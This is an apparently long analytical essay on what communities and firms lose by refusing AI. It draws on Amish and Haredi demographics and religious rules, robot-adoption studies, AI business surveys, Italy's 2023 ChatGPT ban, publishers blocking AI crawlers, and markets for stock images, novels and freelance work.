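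Even so, both sides wanted the Haredi parties' support. Netanyahu's bloc, including the Haredi parties, won 53 seats, the opposition won 48 and the Arab parties won 19. The Jerusalem Post's *Gadi Eisenkot pushes to bring UTJ into government* describes how Eisenkot, who leads the largest opposition party, tried to win over United Torah Judaism (UTJ) while Netanyahu tried to stop him. Israel National News' *Draft deadlock as Eisenkot’s deadline nears* (2026) reports that on 2 December the two parties were still divided over exemptions from military service after 12 hours of talks. A day later they were near an agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Yashar, UTJ near coalition agreement as Naftali Bennett abandoned by B'Yachad*, though UTJ's spiritual leaders had rejected two earlier frameworks.

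A small community's political leverage depends on the electoral system. Israel gives seats to any party with at least 3.25% of the vote, and its voters rarely give one bloc a majority. The Amish are about an eighth of one percent of Americans and have no party. Even if they were as numerous as the Haredim, they would find it harder to win their own seats under American rules, except where they live close together. A small group also loses its leverage if it will only side with one bloc, because that bloc can take its support for granted.

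### AI bans and exceptions for work

Both communities have begun to decide what to do about AI, and most of their rules make allowances for earning a living. Each Amish church makes its own decisions. QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), a partial copy of a magazine article by Erik German, describes an Old Order church in Holmes County that bans smartphones and social media but permits flip phones, solar power, electric bicycles and filtered internet access. One of its ministers, Daniel Wengerd, used a chatbot to write his wife a Valentine. Amish America lists business uses in the county, such as improving emails to clients, reviewing contracts and tracking production figures.

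Haredi rules range more widely. Rabbis of the Skver movement, a Hasidic group, banned AI completely, according to JTA's *Skver Hasidic movement bans use of artificial intelligence*. Israel National News reported that the Karlin-Stolin community forbids teenagers to use AI on their own but lets adults look up necessary information and allows limited use for work. The leaders of Gur, another Hasidic movement, went further than most. Their letter, described in Spiriton (2026), *The Haredim’s New, Liberal Friend*, prohibited software that allows free conversation with AI, even for earning a living, but permitted filtered tools that produce technical output.

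These rules do not bind all Haredim. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, notes that the rabbis who met in Lakewood had no authority over other groups, some of which mocked the idea of a ban. Ruth Tsuria, a researcher at Seton Hall University, informally surveyed ultra-Orthodox Americans in 2025, and 94% of respondents used AI at least once a week. The figure comes from NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Times of Israel report. The survey may well have missed the strictest households, but even half that share would mean many Haredim use AI despite their rabbis' warnings.

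Work seems to be a large part of the reason Haredim use AI. David, a 32-year-old from a conservative Haredi community in Israel, told Spiriton that several friends had removed their strict internet filters because the filters made AI useless for their jobs. A rabbi who strongly opposes AI said two of his daughters use it, one in graphic design and the other in accounting. These people remain members of the community, but its refusal of AI weakens. If AI use is this common, future Haredi growth will be weak evidence of what happens to a group that actually does without AI.

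### What the surrounding society provides

Neither community is self-sufficient. The Amish sell to outsiders and buy tools from them, so they do not live in anything like a no-AI zone. Haredi growth depends partly on "modern standards of living and medicine" (Cahaner and Malach). If hospitals start using AI, members of a community that refuses it will still benefit from it as patients. A refusing society that had to supply its own medicine would probably have higher death rates. The membership equation leaves this out because it assumes that all children survive.

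Israel's Haredim depend more heavily on outsiders, because most Haredi men do not serve in the army and rely on others for defence. Haredim are 14% of Israelis but 23.5% of those eligible for military service, a share that could reach 40% by 2050, according to All Israel News. Only 2,560 entered the army in 2024. The Bank of Israel now treats their conscription as a defence issue with large economic consequences, because the country has needed far more reserve duty since the 7 October 2023 attack.

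Growth makes such arrangements more expensive for everyone else. If each member of a community receives *t* shekels a month from outsiders, and the community is a share *s* of the population, each outsider pays

*t* × *s*/(1 − *s*).

If *t* is 1,000 shekels, a community that makes up 1% of the population costs each outsider about 10 shekels. The cost rises to 167 shekels at the present Haredi share of 14.3%, and to 323 at the 24.4% projected for 2050. A majority that hardly notices 10 shekels may refuse to pay 323. In *Haredim in Israel 2050*, Malach, Yakir and Portal (2026) warn of damage to the economy and to security if Haredi education, employment and military service stay as they are.

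AI could make the support easier to afford. If outsiders' incomes doubled by 2050 while *t* stayed the same, the 323 shekels would be a slightly smaller share of their income than 167 is now. This works only if the community does not ask for more support as other people's incomes rise, and if outsiders still feel any obligation to pay.

The Amish ask less of their neighbours, but they also need exemptions from general rules. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* that Amish parents could take their children out of school after eighth grade, which protects a way of life that requires little formal education. *The Amish who refused to use modern toilets*, by ponder, describes how some Amish practices conflict with health codes, including rules about toilets, as settlements spread. An exemption based on a constitutional right is harder to withdraw than a subsidy in a coalition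 agreement, but courts can overturn their earlier rulings.

Few groups that refuse AI today could match this growth through births. An association of illustrators does not gain members that way, and a secular community that refuses AI for ethical reasons is unlikely to average six children per couple. These groups depend on recruits, so they have to offer something that people brought up with AI want. As with the old trades, the best-known communities are the ones that survived.

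### Whether a wider income gap would drive people out

AI might widen the income gap between these communities and their neighbours enough that many more young people leave. In a simple model, the extra income young people would need to give up family, friends and faith is spread evenly between zero and 200,000 dollars a year. If leaving raises a person's income by 30,000 dollars a year, 15% leave and 85% stay. If the gap doubles to 60,000 dollars, retention falls to 70%, but a community with six children per couple still more than doubles each generation. It stops growing only when the gap reaches about 133,000 dollars and two-thirds of the young people leave.

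The dollar amounts are invented, and the model assumes that people decide independently. In reality, each departure makes the next one easier, because those who leave can offer their friends and siblings a place to stay and help finding work. Beyond some point, retention could therefore fall much faster than the model predicts. With 1.6 children per couple, births would not make up for any of these departures.

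The model also assumes that people who leave can earn as much as outsiders do. Someone with eight years of schooling usually cannot. If AI reduces demand for less educated workers, leaving could become less attractive even as average incomes outside rise. An Amish carpenter might then be better off staying, as long as outsiders kept ordering from him.

AI may affect whether members stay sooner through the information it gives them than through income. Malki, a 21-year-old from an insular Hasidic community, told Spiriton that she had been afraid even of the organisations that help people leave. She asked a chatbot about jobs, relationships and how to tell her parents, and left about a year before the interview. One case doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests why a community might restrict AI even if doing so reduces its income. If AI would otherwise persuade many of its children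 to leave, refusing it could keep the community larger, and perhaps politically stronger, than adopting it would.

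## Statistics on firms that do not adopt: robots and AI

Firms leave better records than religious communities do. Economists can use tax files, customs forms and payrolls to find out which firms bought a new technology and what happened to their rivals. These records cover two of the three possible losses, income and staff, but contain little about influence.

### French factories and their rivals

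The best evidence that non-adopters fall behind competitors concerns industrial robots. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) studied 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Only 598 of them bought robots in those years, but these firms employed about a fifth of the sector's workers. The adopters' value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in materials and services) grew by about 20% more than that of similar firms in the same industry and area, and their total hours of work grew by about 11% more.

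To see what happened to the adopters' rivals, the economists calculated how far each firm's markets overlapped with those of robot users. For every industry in which a firm sells, they multiplied two shares and then added up the results:

exposure = sum of (share of the firm's sales in that industry × share of the industry's sales made by other firms with robots).

Suppose robot users make 30% of sales of metal fittings and 5% of sales of hand tools. A firm that gets 60% of its revenue from fittings and 40% from tools has an exposure of 20% (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5). A firm that gets 90% from fittings and 10% from tools has an exposure of 27.5%. Both belong mainly to the fittings industry, so a slump in fittings would hurt both. If the more exposed firm shrinks more, competition from robot users is a plausible reason.

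For each 10-point rise in competitors' adoption, a firm's hours of work fell by 2.5%. MIT News' *Robots help some firms, even while workers across industries struggle* gives the same figure, but it is the largest of several estimates in the paper and has a wide margin of error, from about 0.4% to 4.6%. It weights firms by their workforce, so large firms dominate it. Counting every firm equally gives a fall of about 1%, which is a better guide to a typical non-adopter because most firms are small. Other versions of the calculation give between 0.6% and 1.3%.

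Robot users accounted for about 20% of employment in the sample. A non-adopter facing 20 points of robot competition would therefore have lost about 2% of its hours over five years by the lower estimate and 5% by the higher one. These losses are relative to a similar firm whose rivals had no robots, so a non-adopter in a growing market could still have added staff. Non-adopters' value added fell by about 1% to 2% for every 10 points of robot competition, but these estimates are less precise, and the larger one is compatible with no loss.

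Adopters probably took business from their rivals by charging less. Among exporters, firms with robots cut their prices by 1% to 6% more than firms without them, though the 1% estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that adopters' growth raised employment in the sector by 0.7%, while their competitors' losses lowered it by 3.9%.

The true losses may have been greater, because the sample includes only firms that were active throughout the six years and so omits any that robot competition drove out of business during that time.

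### Better firms adopt first

Twelve of the 21 French manufacturers with more than 5,000 workers bought robots, compared with 37 of the 34,280 with ten workers or fewer. Large firms may have had better managers or easier access to credit, and might have outgrown their rivals without any robots. Statisticians call this problem *selection bias*: the firms that choose a technology differ from the others before they use it. (It is a fault in a comparison, unlike the selection among competitors that Hendrycks describes.)

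Acemoglu and colleagues adjusted for each firm's size and productivity in 2010, but they could not adjust for things missing from tax files, such as an owner's plans to expand. They acknowledge that firms with better prospects may be more likely to buy robots. This problem affects their estimate for rivals less, because a firm does not choose whether its competitors automate. That estimate could still be too high if adopters were already taking customers from those rivals for other reasons.

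The pattern is similar in Spain and the Netherlands. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) found that Spanish manufacturers lost ground when their competitors adopted robots, and that the adopters were already more productive before they did so. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) found that Dutch adopters produced about 15% more than similar firms without robots and employed 4% more people. Employment fell at competing firms, but wages there rose.

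The rise in wages went to workers whose jobs robots could not easily do, probably because demand for them grew throughout the industry. A firm that refuses to automate may therefore face higher costs as well as fewer orders, since it has to pay its engineers and salespeople enough to keep them from leaving for a firm that uses robots.

An industrial robot can cost between 50,000 and 100,000 dollars including installation and programming, so many small workshops without robots could not afford them. An AI subscription costs far less, so fewer firms go without AI for lack of money, and a refuser's rivals can adopt it more easily.

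### What executives report about AI

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI*. On average, 69% of the firms used some form of AI. Yet more than 90% of executives said it had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not changed productivity, measured as sales per employee. The average reported productivity gain over those three years was 0.29%.

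The executives expected larger changes over the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4%, output rising 0.8% and employment falling 0.7%. These changes are still small. A firm that needs 1.4% less labour per sale cuts its costs by at most about 1.4%. On a $100 job, a refuser would need a human-made premium of no more than $1.40 to match that, compared with $20 in the earlier translator example.

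But the average includes many firms that expect no change. About 12% of executives expected AI to raise productivity by more than 5%, and a firm that refuses AI is at greater risk competing with their companies than with the average one. In the UK, firms in information and communications expected a gain of 2.8%, while those in construction, hospitality and recreation expected much less, so a restaurant can probably refuse AI for longer than a software company can.

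The survey may also miss losses among non-adopters, because it asked executives what AI had done at their own firms. An executive who lost a contract to a rival that used AI might have blamed a weak market and answered that AI had made no difference. The French economists avoided this problem by measuring what happened to each firm and how many of its competitors had robots, instead of asking people to identify the cause.

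Survey estimates of how many firms do not use AI vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues put the share of American firms using AI at 78%, but Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found a share of 18% using a US Census Bureau survey from the same months. Part of the gap comes from firm size. The Census Bureau's sample represents the whole economy, in which the great majority of firms are tiny, and larger firms use AI more. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the Census figure to 32%. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the questions are worded and who answers them.

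The wording of a survey question alone can make a large difference to the measured rate of AI adoption. Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and 10% said they did. It then asked about AI in any business function, and the share rose to between 17% and 20%. Because of the new wording, an accountant who used a chatbot only to draft advertisements could have gone from non-adopter in October to adopter in November.

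Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI more broadly tended to perform better. AI may help these firms, or successful firms may have more time and money to try it. Among firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer areas of their business, and only 2% reported job cuts. The typical competitor of a firm that refused AI therefore still did most of its work without AI.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives at about the same time for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). Of the firms that had not invested in AI, 42% said this was because the technology was too immature and 36% because their workers were not trained to use it. These answers suggest that firms were delaying or lacked the means to adopt AI more often than they were refusing it. Many of the smaller firms planned to start investing in 2026.

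The executives estimated that AI raised productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025. Baslandze and colleagues also calculated the gain from the changes in revenue and employment that the executives attributed to AI, and got only about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. They think the estimates differ mainly because revenue takes time to catch up. Based on the executives' figures, the gains would roughly double in 2026, to more than 2% in highly skilled services.

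Even differences of this size add up if they last, though the loss of market share would be easy to miss in any single year. Suppose a refuser has 10% of a market, and its rivals' sales growth exceeds its own each year by their full productivity gain. After ten years, the refuser has about 9.6% of the market if that yearly gain is 0.4%, and about 8.4% if it is 2%.

The gains were also more closely linked to new products and reaching customers than to cutting costs. A firm that refuses AI could therefore lose business even if it matched its rivals' prices, because they might answer enquiries faster or offer something it did not.

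### Fast-growing firms buy AI first

*AI adoption surges past 50%, and it's changing the software market* (2026), a business report from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and payment software, shows a much larger gap. Among Ramp's customers, the firms that spent most on AI had more than doubled their revenue since the launch of ChatGPT, while those that spent nothing had increased theirs by 15%. If the two groups had started with equal revenue, the non-spenders' share of the combined total would have fallen from 50% to less than 37%, even though their own revenue rose, at least before inflation.

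These figures do not show that AI caused the difference. A start-up with new investors can both double its revenue and spend freely on AI because it has money and plans to grow. Ramp also makes money from business spending, and its customers are not typical firms.

Better evidence comes from *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), by economists at Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. The paper links Ramp's payment records to employment histories at 21,559 American firms, and counts a firm as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. The median adopter's staff grew by 6% in the year before it adopted AI, compared with 1.6% for the median never-adopter. Venture capital investors had backed 34% of the adopters and 9.5% of the never-adopters.

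If those growth rates continued for three years, the adopter's workforce would be about 14% larger than that of a never-adopter that started at the same size. Someone who simply compared the two firms would attribute the whole difference to AI, even though AI had contributed nothing to it.

Kharazian and colleagues reduced this bias by comparing adopters with firms that adopted AI later. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before the earlier group adopted it. The table shows, for each comparison, how many more staff adopters had on average over the two years after adoption.

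| Adopters' spending on AI | Compared with firms that never adopted | Compared with firms that adopted later |
|---|---|---|
| Lower two-thirds | 6.5% more | 0.6% fewer (no clear difference) |
| Top third | 12.6% more | 10.2% more |

The apparent advantage disappears for most adopters under the fairer comparison. It remains for the heaviest spenders, but these were mostly small technology firms, averaging 27 employees, and the gain was statistically clear only in the information sector. The heaviest spenders had also started to differ from later adopters before they bought AI, so some of the 10.2% gain may come from that earlier difference.

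The fairer comparison shows roughly what an ambitious firm loses by waiting to adopt AI, which is close to what it would lose over the same period by refusing. But it does not show whether the firm shrinks or only falls behind firms that adopt. Suppose two rivals each employ 100 people, and one adopts AI. If the adopter grows to 110 and the other stays at 100, the gap is 10%. If customers switch to the adopter, so that it grows to 105 and the other shrinks to 95, the gap is about the same, but the second firm has lost staff. Kharazian and colleagues did not measure how many of a firm's competitors used AI, so their data cannot distinguish these two cases.

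### Do early adopters lose money first?

New technology can reduce productivity before raising it, because staff need training and old routines no longer fit. Economists call this pattern a *J-curve*, after a line that dips before it climbs. McElheran and colleagues (2025) found early productivity losses from AI.

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) cited that finding in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* and looked for the same pattern in the profits of 510 large American companies from 2016 to 2025. They used a language model to score each company's annual filings from 1 (no sign of AI use) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). Among technology companies, the average profit margin was 14.4% at a score of 1, 12.4% at a score of 3 and 17.4% at a score of 5. They found no link between AI and revenue per employee.

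The profits are consistent with a J-curve but do not prove one. The averages for the three scores come partly from different companies, and the most profitable companies may have been best able to afford extensive AI. The scores also depend on what companies choose to tell investors. A company that refuses AI on principle would get the same score as one that had never considered it.

If the J-curve is real, a refuser may do better than rivals that adopt AI for the first few years. Suppose an adopter's profit falls from 100 to 90 for two years, then rises to 130. A refuser whose profit stays at 100 is ahead if a researcher compares the two in the second year, but well behind by the fifth. The refuser could use the early years to build a reputation for human work, but it could also mistake its temporary lead for proof that it will never need AI.

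### Sales experiments and a market for novels

Assigning AI at random can remove selection bias. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven experiments that did this at a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024. In six of them, the retailer randomly gave some shoppers a version of its service with generative AI and others the existing version, at the same prices. In the other, it randomised products instead of shoppers.

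A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3%. AI that improved searches or wrote product descriptions raised them by 2% to 3%, and AI in some advertising had no detectable effect. More visitors bought something, but buyers spent about as much as before. Shoppers without the chatbot had nobody to ask, so a shop with helpful human staff would presumably lose less by refusing it.

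The experiments show what a retailer gains while its competitors stay the same. Fang and colleagues point out that the gains could shrink if the whole industry adopts AI. Suppose two shops each sell 100 items a day, and AI allows one of them to sell 103. If shoppers buy no more in total, the other now sells 97. If both adopt, both may return to 100. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a similar result in a model of automation, where each firm expects to gain market share but the gains cancel out once all firms automate equally. The gains cancel only among firms that adopt, so a firm that refuses still sells 97 items or fewer.

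The closest evidence of AI users taking sales from non-users comes from self-published fiction. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 novels published between January 2023 and March 2026, most of them sold on Amazon. They classed a fifth of the books as more than 25% AI text. These books sold worse than average, making up 12.1% of all sales, while the 62.9% of books with no detected AI text made up 71.7%.

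The share of sales going to books without AI text fell from nearly 100% in early 2023 to about 60% in the second quarter of 2026. There are also signs that these books lost revenue in absolute terms. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared what books earned up to 90 days after publication, so that older books had no advantage. In seven of eight genres, books without AI text published in 2025 earned less on average than those published in 2023. The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where average revenue per book rose by 35%. AI text reached this genre last and was least common there.

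That contrast suggests competition from AI, though changes in readers' tastes could also have produced it. The total number of new books matters too, because more human authors would also have divided readers' spending. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew 9-fold, but their sample contains no books from before 2023, so much of that growth comes from how they built the sample. The comparison of earnings just after publication is more reliable.

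Authors who use AI can make up for lower earnings per book by publishing more. Of 385 author names that kept releasing books with substantial AI text, 287 increased their monthly output after the first such book. A novelist who refuses AI and needs a year for each book cannot do the same. She also cannot easily charge a premium, since none of the books in the sample disclosed whether they contained AI text. The number of competing books would reduce her earnings even if hers were better than nearly all of them.

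Freelancers describe a similar fall in prices. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh who find work through online platforms, describes people who adopted AI to avoid being replaced by it. They said that tasks took everyone less time and that pay then fell. One case suggests that a client's belief that AI can do a task can lower its price, even if AI does it badly. The interviews cannot show how far pay fell or how much of the fall AI caused, but a freelancer who refused AI would face the same clients and lower offers.

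### Why the effects may grow

AI has improved a great deal since executives answered the surveys in the winter of 2025–26. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In METR's original measurements, this length doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

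The executives were also looking back over three years, and their firms hardly used AI for much of that time. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In surveys by Yotzov and colleagues, the productivity gain that British executives predicted over three years rose from 1.5% in early 2025 to 1.9% the following winter. Over the same months, the share of British firms without AI fell from 39% to 29%.

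Better AI does not always give a firm an advantage. A law firm might use AI to draft a contract in a minute and still wait three weeks for the client to approve it. If drafting takes 10% of the total time, doing it instantly saves only that 10%. AI is also improving faster at some tasks than others. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff scored AI-designed evaluations and found none useful, and models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. A firm that refuses AI may have longer to adapt if its work depends on such judgement than if it writes standard software.

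Surveys may also miss gains that adopters pass on to customers, as in Cochrane's treadmill. Suppose AI allows each worker to produce 25% more, and competition then lowers prices by 20%. Adopters' revenue per worker stays the same (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), so a survey would find no gain. A refuser that charges the new price without producing more loses 20% of its revenue per worker. Small gains among adopters therefore do not show that refusers have little to lose. Researchers would need to track prices and the sales of firms without AI to measure that loss.

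### Refusers are hidden in the averages

None of these datasets identifies firms that refuse AI on principle, and some of those firms may count as adopters. An illustration studio that draws everything by hand on principle but uses AI for its accounts would be an AI user in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. Conversely, a firm that pays nothing for AI would be a never-adopter in Ramp's data even if its employees used free chatbots every day.

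The average non-adopter may lose much less than a firm that refuses AI on principle. Many firms go without AI because it would do little for them, but a firm that refuses on principle would do so however much it could gain. Suppose 95 of 100 non-adopters could save 1% of their costs with AI, and the other five could save 20% but refuse on principle. The average non-adopter gives up a saving of just under 2%, about a tenth of what each refuser gives up.

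Refusers may also have strengths that the average non-adopter lacks. Yarn Spinner's staff once wrote books on machine learning, so the firm has little in common with a business that cannot train its workers to use AI. Unlike a firm that is merely late to adopt, a firm that refuses publicly can also advertise its refusal to attract customers or employees who share its views.

The robot studies therefore suggest that refusers will lose something when their competitors automate, but a refuser can't use them to estimate its own loss. A survey could get closer by asking firms without AI whether they would use it if it were cheap and reliable, then following those that said no, including any that closed. The survey would have to be large, because if one firm in 100 refused on principle, one the size of Yotzov and colleagues' would find only about 60 refusers, spread over four countries and every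 industry from banking to construction. Researchers can avoid the problem of firms choosing for themselves whether to adopt if a government takes the technology away from everyone, as Italy briefly did with ChatGPT in 2023.

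## Experiments and natural experiments: the cost of going without AI and the premium for human work

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ruled that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy. It restored access on 28 April, after adding an age check and letting people object to the use of their data for training. The ban came without warning, and the regulator's reasons were unrelated to who gained or lost from the technology. This makes it a *natural experiment*, an event outside researchers' control that separates otherwise similar groups and lets researchers compare them.

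### A month without ChatGPT in Italy

Programmers were among the first to use ChatGPT for work, and many leave a daily public record of their work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian users who belonged to a company or other organisation became about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software. They recovered within days. But releases are rare, and other measures of their activity showed no clear change.

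A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no clear effect on output overall. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers resolved somewhat fewer reported faults, while less experienced ones did more work and were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days.

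This result may reflect ChatGPT's flaws in 2023 more than the effects of going without AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and beginners are less likely than experienced programmers to notice a wrong answer. Newer systems make far fewer such mistakes, so the benefit of going without them has probably disappeared. The ban was also easy to get around. Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, and they searched much more for VPNs, which hide a user's location. The larger study covers only four working days of the ban, which is too short for a programmer to lose a client.

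Investors seemed to expect larger losses. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 similar firms elsewhere in Europe. ChatGPT could most easily do or speed up work in information and professional services, and during the ban, shares in the Italian firms in these industries did about 9% worse than the comparison predicted. The Italian stock market overall showed no clear reaction. Smaller and younger firms did about 7% worse than larger and older ones, perhaps because ChatGPT had been helping them catch up.

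A fall of 9% is too large to reflect one month's lost work. If a company is worth 20 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit lowers its value by only 1/240, or about 0.4%. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for years, or something else may have pushed these shares down. The shares did not clearly recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back, which fits either explanation. The published version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts, and its abstract does not mention the 9% fall.

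The analysts' situation is closer to a refuser's, because those based in Italy lost ChatGPT while foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies kept it. The 2023 version followed 177 analysts and found that those in Italy issued fewer profit forecasts than their foreign rivals during the ban. The published version adds that forecasts became less accurate, with a greater decline among analysts whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use.

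The analysts who suffered most from Italy's ChatGPT ban had built the tool into their routine and then lost it overnight. A group that has always refused AI has other ways of working, so the ban may overstate the harm of refusal in the first month. It also doesn't capture slower losses, because it was too short for investors to stop reading Italian analysts.

### News publishers that blocked AI crawlers

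Some refusers worry less about using AI than about supplying text to it. AI companies collect text from the web with programs called crawlers, and a publisher can ask them to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. A newspaper that does this may still use AI in its newsroom, but it risks losing influence, because chatbots may mention it less often and fewer people may then visit its website.

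In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied 30 newspaper websites, 24 of which eventually blocked AI crawlers, mostly from mid-2023. They compared each site that had just blocked crawlers with sites that had not yet blocked them or never did. In the six weeks after a block, visits were about 7% lower than if the site had let the crawlers in.

Crawlers can inflate visitor counts, so Zhao and Berman checked the result against the browsing records of a panel of American households. The estimated loss was again close to 7%, but the margin of error included zero. The effect was no longer statistically clear after about 20 weeks, and the news sites ranked 101st to 500th in size showed no fall.

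It is also hard to see how the block could have reduced visits so quickly, since few readers reached newspapers through chatbots in 2023. Zhao and Berman think the more likely explanation is that chatbots named the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But blocking a crawler does not remove articles from a model that has already trained on them. Some publishers did lift their blocks in 2024, which suggests they came to doubt the policy.

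The main estimates stop at May 2024, when Google began showing AI-written summaries above its search results. If more people now get their news from such summaries, a publisher that stays out of them could lose more readers than these newspapers did. It could also lose fewer if readers have to visit its site for news the summaries lack.

### What happened when a marketplace let AI images in

In December 2022, one of the largest marketplaces for stock images (photographs and illustrations that businesses license for articles and advertisements) began accepting AI-generated images, which sellers had to label. It excluded them from some subject areas, mainly because of legal worries about brand names, and these areas show roughly what would have happened without AI. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares them with the areas that allowed AI-generated images. The table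 gives newer estimates from the abstract of a talk, *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026).

| Change caused by admitting AI images | Whole market | Work made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

As a group, artists who worked without AI lost income and members in absolute terms. For every 100 images that buyers would have licensed without AI images on the market, they licensed 182, of which 72 came from artists working without AI and 110 were AI images. Those artists' share of sales fell from 100% to about 40%. Of the 110 AI images, 82 were additional sales and 28 replaced human work.

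Sales of work made without AI and the number of artists making it fell by almost the same proportion, so the average remaining artist sold about as much as before. This resembles the valley in which the refusing group shrinks but the families who stay are no poorer. However, the artists who stayed may have lost sales. Those who left seem to have been weaker and presumably sold less than average. If so, their leaving would have raised the average unless those who stayed sold less than before. Some of those counted as leaving may also have switched to AI.

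The marketplace sets one price for all images, and AI images carried labels. Refusers' losses therefore came from buyers finding AI images that suited them, rather than from lower prices or hidden AI use, the usual explanations. Fixed prices also prevented artists from charging extra for human work, so the data cannot show whether some buyers would have paid more for it.

In the 2025 version, production of images on niche subjects shifted almost completely to AI, probably because few artists had previously found those subjects worth photographing. Artists who did not use AI kept more of their business in pictures of people. Selling such a picture requires the consent of the person shown, which may be harder to get when AI has generated the likeness.

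The estimates changed substantially between versions. The 2025 paper put the rise in total sales at 39%, less than half the newer figure. Artists may also have moved from subjects open to AI to those closed to it, which would make the damage look larger than it was. Both versions still report that human production and sales fell while the market grew.

Artists who did not take up AI as a main tool also lost attention on Pixiv, a site where artists post anime and manga art mostly for an audience. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) found in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* that after the launch of a prominent image generator, these illustrators posted significantly less and viewers bookmarked their illustrations less often. Comic artists lost less, because the pictures in a comic have to match one another closely and early generators were bad at that. An illustrator with fewer bookmarks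 has less influence, and probably fewer commissions later.

By contrast, buyers of 3D models have so far bought few AI-made ones. CGTrader, which sells digital models to architects and game designers, began letting sellers offer AI-made models in about 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the company reported that these made up about 17% of uploads but only 2.6% of sales and about 1.1% of revenue. By those figures, AI-made models sold on average for about 42% of the price of human-made ones.

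The contrast with stock images probably reflects quality more than loyalty to human makers. A blogger can use a slightly odd picture, but a designer has to be able to edit a 3D model and fit it into a larger project. CGTrader's human sellers also already had years of work on the site when AI arrived. If quality is the reason, their advantage will last only until AI can make good enough 3D models.

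### Firms that replaced freelancers with AI

Clients who buy work directly from freelancers can stop buying it altogether. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp payment records to follow firms that had bought work through freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022, before ChatGPT. The platforms' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. An update, *What the jobs report won't show* (Moretti, 2026), puts the two shares at 0.10% and almost 6% in early 2026, and reports that 58.5% of the firms using freelancers in 2022 had stopped entirely.

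Some of the firms that stopped buying freelance work would have stopped anyway. Every firm in the sample was buying it in early 2022, so the number doing so was almost certain to fall. A firm that needed a logo that spring, for example, would not need a new one every year. Stevens tried to account for this by comparing firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had relied on them less. The heavy users cut their freelance spending more and raised their AI spending more.

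The firms that relied most on freelancers spent three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. Firms that relied on freelancers somewhat less spent 30 cents more. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two, which would mean a saving of 70% to 97%.

These savings are probably overstated. The heaviest users spent unusually large amounts on freelancers in late 2021, so part of the later drop in spending may have been a return to normal. Ramp's records also leave out the time of employees who now do the job with AI. If a client replaces a $100 freelance job with $30 of AI and $40 of an employee's time, it saves $30, not $70.

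Job advertisements show a smaller change in the same direction. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a study by Demirci and colleagues in which postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could do fell by 21% compared with more manual work. Postings for image work fell by 17%. It also cites evidence that even highly rated freelancers lost work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the jobs left in exposed fields tended to be more complex and better paid, which could suit skilled workers who refuse AI. It warns that freelance platforms are a small and unusual part of the labour market, since most of the work is done under short contracts with individuals.

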